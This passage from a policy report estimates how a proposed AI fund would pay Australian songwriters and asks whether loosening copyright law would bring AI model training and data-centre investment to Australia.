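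Australian songwriters' share of audio streams in Australia fell from 13.6% in 2020–21 to 8.5% in 2025–26. APRA AMCOS blames the volume of music from overseas and the algorithms that recommend it. AI-generated uploads may add to that volume, but the decline began before music generators worked well.

### Dividing the creatives' fund

The $350 million fund was meant for all creative fields, so any estimate of what musicians would receive has to begin with music's share. Nobody has announced one. The calculation below uses these assumptions:

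1. Music gets 16% of the fund, or $56 million. This is roughly the music industry's $10.76 billion in revenue compared with the $67 billion at which ARIA's chief executive valued the creative and media industries.
2. Administration takes 12%, close to APRA AMCOS's present costs, which leaves about $49 million.
3. Songs and recordings get equal halves, so songwriters share $24.6 million.
4. The 63,880 members who earned royalties in Australia last year are the ones who qualify.

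If those members shared the money equally, each would receive about $386 a year. That is 2.6% of the median artist's income in 2023–24.

Collecting societies normally pay according to use, and streams are the obvious measure. Australians played 107 billion audio streams in 2025–26, and about 9.1 billion of them (8.5%) were of songs by Australian members. The fund would pay $2,709 for every million of these streams. If streams are as unevenly spread as artists' incomes, the bottom three-quarters of members average about 34,000 streams each. The table compares a member with that many streams to two more successful songwriters, assuming that each wrote their songs alone and has no publisher.

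| Songwriter | Equal shares | By streams, Australians only | By streams, foreign songwriters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member, 34,000 streams | $386 | $93 | $8 |
| Established writer, 1 million streams | $386 | $2,709 | $230 |
| Top earner, 100 million streams | $386 | $270,900 | $23,000 |

The last column matters because the treaty rule on national treatment would probably require the fund to pay foreign owners too. Almost all the money would then leave the country, as most streaming royalties do now.

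The typical member might get even less than the table shows, because streaming income is probably more concentrated than income from music as a whole. Infinite Catalog (2026) analysed Spotify's data in *Louder & Clearer 2026* and found that income per artist had fallen by 3.7% since 2022. Over that period, about $1.2 billion moved from small and mid-level artists to those generating more than $2 million each, and fewer than 80 artists received 81% of it.

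A musician who also owns recordings would have a claim on the other half of the music money, which might roughly double these amounts. Music's share of the fund is the weakest assumption, and it could be far lower if the administrator looked only at what companies copy. In an existing pool, for example, Copyright Agency (2026) gives music 1% of what governments pay for copying, mostly because officials copy text. If music received 1% of the AI fund, an equal share would be $24. If songwriters received the entire $350 million with no costs deducted, they would get about $5,500 each.

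The fund would also fall well short of the losses Goldmedia predicted. If AI took 23% of APRA AMCOS's present revenue, the loss would be about $197 million a year, and the $24.6 million for songs would replace an eighth of it. Actual losses may be much smaller, in which case the fund would replace a larger share of them.

Some of the money would also arrive late or go to the wrong person. In June 2025 APRA AMCOS was holding $56 million for songs whose owners were unidentified or in dispute, even though nearly 90% of the money it distributes comes from services that report every song they use. An AI fund would have no such reports unless developers handed over their file lists. When members complained about unpaid royalties, APRA AMCOS replied in its *Statement on royalty payments and collection* (2026) that the $238.5 million it listed as payable was only awaiting its normal payment dates.

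### US$3,000 a book

Anthropic's settlement with American authors came to about US$3,000 a book, before lawyers' fees and the publisher's share. APRA AMCOS paid royalties on just over two million songs and compositions in 2025–26. At the same rate, a settlement covering all of them would come to about US$6 billion, many times the society's annual revenue.

The settlement is a poor guide to a licence fee because Anthropic was paying to end a lawsuit over pirated copies. Losing at trial could have cost the company tens of billions of dollars if the court had awarded the maximum US damages for deliberate infringement. The settlement amount reflected that risk more than how useful any book was to a model.

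The settlement also gave Anthropic no licence. It covered only past conduct and required the company to destroy the pirated files. It paid only for books whose owners had registered them with the United States Copyright Office in time, a step most independent Australian musicians never take for their songs.

However, a licence would not necessarily be cheaper. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal under which an AI company would pay US$5,000 to train on a book for three years, with half going to the author. HarperCollins asked each author first. But the deal covered a limited selection of non-fiction titles, whereas almost no single track is essential to a music generator.

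### How much licensed generators could pay

Licence fees for music generators depend partly on how much the generators earn. In November 2025, Suno reported revenue of about US$200 million a year. If it paid the 30% that GEMA asks for compositions, and the same again for recordings, music owners around the world would share about US$120 million a year. Spotify paid US$11 billion for 2025, according to Hypebot (2026), so Suno's payments would be about 1% of Spotify's. Suno's revenue has probably grown since then, and other generators would pay too. Even so, total licence fees would have to be far larger to make much difference to an ordinary musician's income.

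A large copyright owner could still do well, because it can demand a minimum payment or a lump sum instead of waiting for a share of sales. That money goes first to the company that signs the deal.

### What labels pass on

The 29 organisations that wrote to labels and publishers in June 2026 feared that artists would not get a fair share. The European Music Managers Alliance coordinated the letter, and Australia's Association of Artist Managers signed it. The organisations complained that new artists had to accept broad AI clauses to get signed, and that labels and publishers included artists already under contract in AI deals unless those artists objected (Houghton 2026, *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals*).

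The industry tells governments that an opt-out isn't good enough, but it uses one itself when it includes artists unless they object. The signatories wanted specific consent, no penalty for refusing, and published percentages for the artist, the label and the AI company. They also objected to labels treating AI money as general company income. The Line of Best Fit reported that Roberto Neri, chief executive of the British songwriters' body The Ivors Academy, wanted songwriters to have "a fair share of the value created".

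Neither The Line of Best Fit nor Houghton reported a reply from the labels. The previous October, Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, had told staff that the company would not license models that used an artist's voice, or put existing songs into new ones, without the artist's consent. This policy addresses part of the complaint, but it does not commit Universal to asking artists before licensing their recordings for training.

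No major label has published how it splits AI money with artists, but ordinary recording contracts give some idea. If an AI company pays $100 to use one recording, an artist on a typical major-label contract might be entitled to about $25. If the label has not yet recovered the artist's advance, it keeps that $25 as repayment. An artist who released the same track through a distributor charging 15% would receive $85.

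Lump sums are harder to divide, because the contract may not specify which artists earned them. Labels faced this problem in 2018, when they sold Spotify shares they had received in licensing deals. Sony paid artists a portion in cash even if they still owed money on their advances, while Warner counted the payments against those debts. Labels face the same choice with AI deals that include company shares or one-off settlements.

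Session musicians would probably get nothing from the $100. *The unsung* (2026), a study of session musicians in Australia, found that many work without a written contract and have no right to further payment when others use the recording. Those with contracts tended to earn higher fees. The study suggests giving session musicians a legal right to ongoing payment, which would help with streaming and broadcasting as well as AI.

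Songwriters have better protection, but it may not apply to AI training. APRA members are guaranteed at least half of the royalties for public performance, according to AGSC, the screen composers' guild. Training uses the separate right to copy, and AMCOS paid 92% of its royalties to Australian publishers in 2024–25 and only 2% directly to Australian writers. A writer's share of the money from a training licence would therefore depend mostly on the publishing contract. Many contracts give the writer the larger share, but the publisher can keep that share until it has recovered any advance it paid the writer.

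A common fund could avoid some of these problems by paying people directly. PPCA already pays registered featured Australian artists their share of broadcast fees this way, so a label can't keep the money to recover an advance. Parliament could require a similar split in a statutory licence and add a share for session musicians. It could also set a minimum share for artists in voluntary deals without changing the permission rule.

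## Would a change in the law bring AI training to Australia?

Copyright is territorial, so Australia's Copyright Act does not apply when a company copies songs in Texas, even if it then sells the finished model to Australians. This gives AI companies a strong position in the negotiations. The case for changing the law depends largely on how much training the change would bring to Australia.

### An Australian song in an American model

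Suppose a developer downloads the Hobart songwriter's track in California and trains a music generator on it. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) explains that section 36 of Australia's Copyright Act covers only acts done in Australia. The songwriter also has copyright in the United States, but would normally have to sue there, where the developer could argue fair use.

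The songwriter might instead object to the developer offering the finished model in Australia. The closest court ruling is English. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image model, but dropped its claims about training at the end of the trial because the evidence did not support them. That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in infringing copies. Getty argued that bringing the model into Britain infringed copyright because making it there would have done so (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

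The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that a model could be an "article" that someone imports, according to CMS, but rejected the claim because Stability's model contained no infringing copies. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal, saying the point was new and the appeal had "a real prospect of success". According to the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she also wanted her order to show that Getty had abandoned the training claims, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week. Even if Getty wins, British law will not cover training abroad, a limit that the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) also describes.

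English rulings do not bind Australian courts, and Australian law is worded differently. The English case depended on the phrase "infringing copy". The Australian ban on importing applies to an article if the importer knew, or should have known, that making it in Australia would have infringed copyright. No Australian court has decided whether this covers a model that was trained on copied songs but contains none. An Australian songwriter could argue that it does, because copying songs for training is part of making the model. A developer would reply that making an article infringes copyright only if the article is itself a copy.

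The argument would fail against many music generators anyway, because nobody imports them into Australia. Stability let people download its model, but a company can keep a model on American servers and send Australian customers only the tracks it produces. If one of those tracks reproduces a substantial part of a song, the songwriter may have a claim in Australia wherever the training took place, though such claims help only with near-copies. In Europe, Advocate General Szpunar suggested in November that Google could be liable for infringing responses from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

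### The law where training happens now

The Productivity Commission cites an estimate that the United States had just under three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. China had just under 15% and the European Union 5%. All other countries, including Australia, shared just under 7%. The estimate covers both training and running models and is based on an incomplete list of large computing clusters, but the American lead is too big for these limitations to matter much.

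American judges disagree about whether training AI is fair use. In June 2025 two judges in California ruled for AI companies in cases about books. The judge in the case against Meta thought such training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works, but the writers suing Meta had not offered enough evidence of this harm. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from its competitor Westlaw. The court distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, so the decision doesn't settle whether training music generators is fair use.

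Japan and Singapore permit AI training through legislation. Since 2019, Japanese law has let people use a work for purposes other than enjoying what it expresses, including data analysis. Developers can train AI commercially on copyrighted works without asking or paying the owners, who have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. This limit might rule out training a model to reproduce a particular singer's songs.

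Singapore's 2021 exception covers "computational data analysis". Developers must have lawful access to the work, so they can't get around a paywall, but copyright owners can't forbid the analysis by contract. According to the Productivity Commission, Singapore is the only country known to have introduced a copyright exception to help AI training.

| Country | Is commercial training without permission lawful? | Can an owner refuse? |
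|---|---|---|
| United States | Disputed; courts decide case by case | Only where training is not fair use |
| Japan | Usually | No, unless the use causes unreasonable harm |
| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | No, but the owner can restrict access |
| Australia | No, under the usual reading of the Act | Yes |

These laws are some evidence of what an Australian exception would achieve. Japan's has been in force for seven years and Singapore's for five, yet both countries are in the group that shared 7% of computing capacity. A generous copyright rule has not been enough to draw the industry to either country. The comparison isn't entirely fair to reformers, though, because Singapore is short of land and Japan imports most of its energy. Developers also had little reason to leave the United States while they expected to win there.

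### Running a model and training one

Companies use data centres both to train models and to run them for customers, and copyright affects these two activities differently.

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The developer has to copy the training data to the site, or at least feed it to the chips there, which is why Australian copyright law applies to training done in Australia. The site can be far from customers, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Running a model requires the file of numbers that training produced, but not the songs or books used to train it. Companies have good reasons to run models near their customers, who get faster replies and can keep sensitive data in the country.

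Copyright Agency's *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) therefore argued that Australia doesn't need an exception to host data centres. Scott Farquhar of the Tech Council disagreed and called copyright law a barrier to "training or hosting" models. He may be right in theory. If an Australian court agreed with the Munich court that memorised lyrics are copies inside a model, loading the model onto a server in Sydney could infringe copyright. But this risk has not stopped the two companies at the centre of the dispute.

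In December 2025, weeks after the government ruled out a text and data mining exception, OpenAI signed a deal with NextDC, an Australian data-centre company. Information Age reported that the deal was worth $7 billion and that OpenAI would be the first major customer of a large AI data centre NextDC plans to build in western Sydney. The deal did not depend on a change to copyright law, although OpenAI says it will not build a training centre in Australia unless the law changes.

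Anthropic signed its first Australian data-centre deal in September 2026, while the government was still consulting on the leaked options. It will reportedly lease part of a $32 billion hub that Zerra DC, a Singaporean developer, has proposed for the Western Downs in Queensland. As of 17 September, the local council had not approved the project. Information Age reported that Anthropic was expected to use the site to run its Claude models, but not to train them unless the law changed. The $32 billion is the value of the whole hub, so it is not a measure of Anthropic's spending. It is unclear how much the lease overlaps with the US$15 billion investment that Anthropic has tied to copyright.

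These deals are good evidence that companies will build data centres in Australia to run models under the present law, but weaker evidence about training. Both companies may have signed partly because they expected the law to change, and a site that runs models today could train them later if it has suitable chips and connections. Politicians should still not count the deals as benefits of copyright reform. A company that threatens to withhold "investment" could mean only investment in training.

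Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS said in September that investment conditional on rewriting property law "is not investment". But his organisation wants AI training to happen in Australia if companies license the music. "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," he said.

### What the economic estimates measure

Reformers most often cite the figure of $115 billion a year. Farquhar used it in a July 2025 speech calling for more data centres and looser copyright rules. AAP reported him as saying that AI infrastructure could contribute up to that much to the economy by 2030. *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025), published by the University of Sydney, urged readers to treat such claims carefully because technology companies have a commercial interest in Australian regulation.

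The number comes from *Australia’s Generative AI opportunity* (2023), by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia. The study estimated the annual gains if Australian businesses adopted generative AI slowly ($45 billion), at a medium pace ($75 billion) or fast ($115 billion). About 70% of the value would come from workers producing more, 20% from better-quality work and 10% from new products and services. The study did not estimate a separate gain from training models in Australia. An accountant in Perth who saves an hour a day with Claude adds the same amount to the total wherever Anthropic trained it.

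The Productivity Commission's figure of $116 billion is similar but measures something slightly different. The Commission expected AI in general to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, and 4.3% of Australia's yearly output is about $116 billion, which it called a "back of the envelope estimate". A much smaller productivity gain, at the low end of other studies, would reduce the figure to $26 billion. The Commission wrote that most of the economic benefits would come from using AI models rather than training them.

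A study that OpenAI paid for divides up the gains most usefully. Merom (2025), in *Australia’s AI Opportunities*, estimated that AI could add $142 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030:

- $112 billion from businesses adopting AI
- $12 billion from Australian companies building AI products for the local market
- $6 billion from hosting the computing that Australians need
- $11 billion from exports, including $3 billion from computing

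The $3 billion covers both training models for global developers and running models for businesses in neighbouring countries. Even if all of it came from training, it would be only about 2% of the total. The study also lists five main barriers to achieving the gains, including infrastructure, skills and public trust, but not copyright. Copyright's absence is striking in research funded by OpenAI, although Merom was writing about AI as a whole and OpenAI is concerned with one kind of project.

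Nobody has modelled how a change in Australian copyright law would affect investment in AI training. The Productivity Commission pointed to a British study, which found that a commercial text and data mining exception would increase related investment by £0.8–1.8 billion, and called the effect "very modest" for an economy of that size. Australia's economy is roughly half as large, so a crude adjustment gives about A$0.8–1.8 billion. A single large training centre could easily cost more than that, but the estimate is far below the tens of billions that companies have mentioned in connection with copyright.

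The consultancy Deloitte is more optimistic about infrastructure. It estimated that becoming a digital infrastructure hub could add up to $134 billion to Australia's GDP over 25 years, or about $5.4 billion a year, on top of the gains from using AI. It also estimated that this could create an average of 14,300 jobs. These estimates cover digital infrastructure in general, so AI training would account for only part of the gains, and copyright reform for a smaller part.

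### Power, land, chips and tax

Developers consider much more than copyright when choosing where to train AI models. The Productivity Commission cited electricity costs and the supply of skilled workers, and concluded that removing the copyright barrier was potentially "necessary, but not sufficient".

Land and energy are Australia's best advantages. Merom lists available land, comparatively affordable renewable energy and experienced data-centre operators among the country's strengths. A big training site can use as much electricity as a city, so its developer needs a quick grid connection as well as low electricity prices. To serve export markets, Australia would need 50% more computing capacity than it has planned and about $14 billion of extra data-centre investment.

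Researchers at Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing the most advanced models, while most of the money went on chips, other equipment and staff. Australia has no particular advantage in chips, because it does not make advanced ones and developers pay similar prices for them in most rich countries. It is weaker on staff. Merom found that Australia accounted for only 0.2% of the large AI models trained since 2022, and that funding for AI research had fallen by 46%. A company can operate a distant data centre with few researchers nearby, but then most of the highly paid jobs stay overseas.

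Tax also favours the United States. Its federal company tax rate is 21%, compared with Australia's 30% for large companies, although American states add their own taxes. Since 2025 American law has again let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, and many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. The equipment rules matter a great deal when most of a project's cost is equipment that becomes outdated within a few years.

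The best argument for reform is that copyright, unlike these other factors, can make training unlawful. A developer can pay more for electricity, but if it can't license the open web at any price, it can't lawfully train a general language model on that material in Australia. Australia has more land and energy than Singapore or Japan, and could compete well for sites in the region if its copyright rules were similar to theirs. The argument is weaker for music generators, which can use a few large licensed catalogues, so it doesn't show that an exception has to include music.

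The Productivity Commission warned that extended collective licensing might fail to attract developers if they could copy the same works for free elsewhere. The more a scheme paid musicians, the less it would appeal to a company that expected to win on fair use in America. A very cheap scheme might attract more training, but musicians would get little in return for losing the right to refuse. Companies might still pay something for legal certainty, particularly if American courts start to rule against them.

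### What Australia would gain or give up

If training stays abroad, refusing reform will not keep Australian songs out of AI models. The right the alliance defends currently has little effect on how the largest developers use songs on the open web. It still matters to a musician dealing with an Australian company, and it would matter more if developers wanted to train in Australia for other reasons, such as cheap power.

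Refusing to change the law may also protect musicians elsewhere. Victoria Oakley, the chief executive of IFPI, the global recording industry body, said in November that AI companies "just need one safe harbour" to train on music from anywhere in the world. She also rejected the claim that countries must give in to the companies' demands to attract investment (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Global music industry body warns Australia against weakening AI copyright law*). Her first point is partly out of date, since Japan and Singapore already have broad exceptions. But if American courts decided that training on music was not fair use, another country with such an exception and plenty of land and power would be very useful to a developer that wanted to avoid paying. Australia might then attract investment mainly because it had weakened the position of songwriters in the United States and Britain.

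The opposite risk is that Australia changes its law and gets little in return. The Productivity Commission noted that if Parliament introduced an exception and later repealed it, the repeal would not undo training done in the meantime. A developer could train models in Queensland for a few years, copy them to another country in hours and install its next chips elsewhere. Parliament could reduce this risk by protecting only companies that had already made a specified investment, and by setting an end date for the protection. Neither option in the leaked slides is known to include such terms.

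The Commission preferred to wait three years, partly because the American cases could change how Australia compares with the US even if Australia does nothing. If US courts require licences, Australia will look more attractive under its existing law. If they allow training for free, an Australian exception would only match what companies already have in the US. But Australia could lose investment by waiting. Deloitte argued that companies are making their investment decisions now, and that the countries with the right infrastructure will benefit for at least fifteen years. The deals with NextDC and Zerra DC suggest that Australia can win some of that investment while it waits.

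### Conditions on selling models in Australia

Some people want to get around territoriality by regulating the sale of models instead of the copying done to train them. In November 2024 a Senate inquiry recommended that developers of AI products should have to disclose the copyright works in their training data, and license and pay for them. Such a rule could apply to every company with Australian customers, wherever it trained its model.

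Governments often regulate imports according to how they were made. Australia, for example, bans imports of illegally logged timber and requires importers to check where their timber came from. But whether the timber is illegal depends on the law of the country where it was logged. A similar copyright rule would allow any model whose training was lawful in America or Japan. To help Australian musicians, Parliament would have to apply an Australian standard to copying that another country allows.

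According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, the duty to have a policy on opt-outs should apply to developers selling general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they trained them. A preamble is not binding in the way a law's articles are, and it is uncertain how far regulators can enforce this one. Bell also asks how the Australian government would enforce its planned law against foreign companies, and whether Australian owners would have an effective remedy.

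The conditions could take several forms, and some are much more realistic than others:

- Disclosure. Companies would have to list the works they trained on. This would help musicians to sue overseas or negotiate, but a regulator in Canberra would struggle to check a list that a developer compiled in California.
- Payment. Companies would pay a share of their Australian revenue to creators, much as in Martin Senftleben's proposal. This would be easier to enforce than disclosure, but musicians could not refuse.
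- Permission. Companies could sell only models trained on licensed works. This comes closest to what the alliance's founders want, but most existing models would probably fail the test.

A permission rule would be hard to maintain because Australia is a small market, with about 1.7% of the world's economic activity by Merom's figure. A company might pay a charge to keep its Australian customers, but it would probably not retrain its main model for them. If it withdrew instead, Australian businesses would lose access to that model, and the estimates suggest that using AI is worth far more to the economy than training it. People could still download publicly released models from overseas.

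The rule would also have to deal with models that companies have already trained. Bell points out that exempting them would favour established developers, because new competitors would face stricter obligations. A charge on revenue avoids most of this problem, since it could apply equally to old and new models.

Australia has tried something similar with news. In 2021 Parliament passed a law that could force large platforms to bargain with publishers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week, the government amended the bill, and Google and Facebook then signed deals. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced it would not renew its deals. The law brought publishers significant money for a few years, but it worked only while the platforms thought carrying news was worth the cost. AI companies would find it harder to leave out one kind of content, because they can't easily remove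 music from a model they have already trained.

The United States might object to any of these conditions. Its government has threatened tariffs against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies, and a charge on AI revenue would fall mostly on American firms. Australia would have a better defence if it applied the charge equally to Australian developers and used the money to pay foreign songwriters as well as local ones. But most of the money would then go overseas, as it would under a fund that followed the treaty rules.
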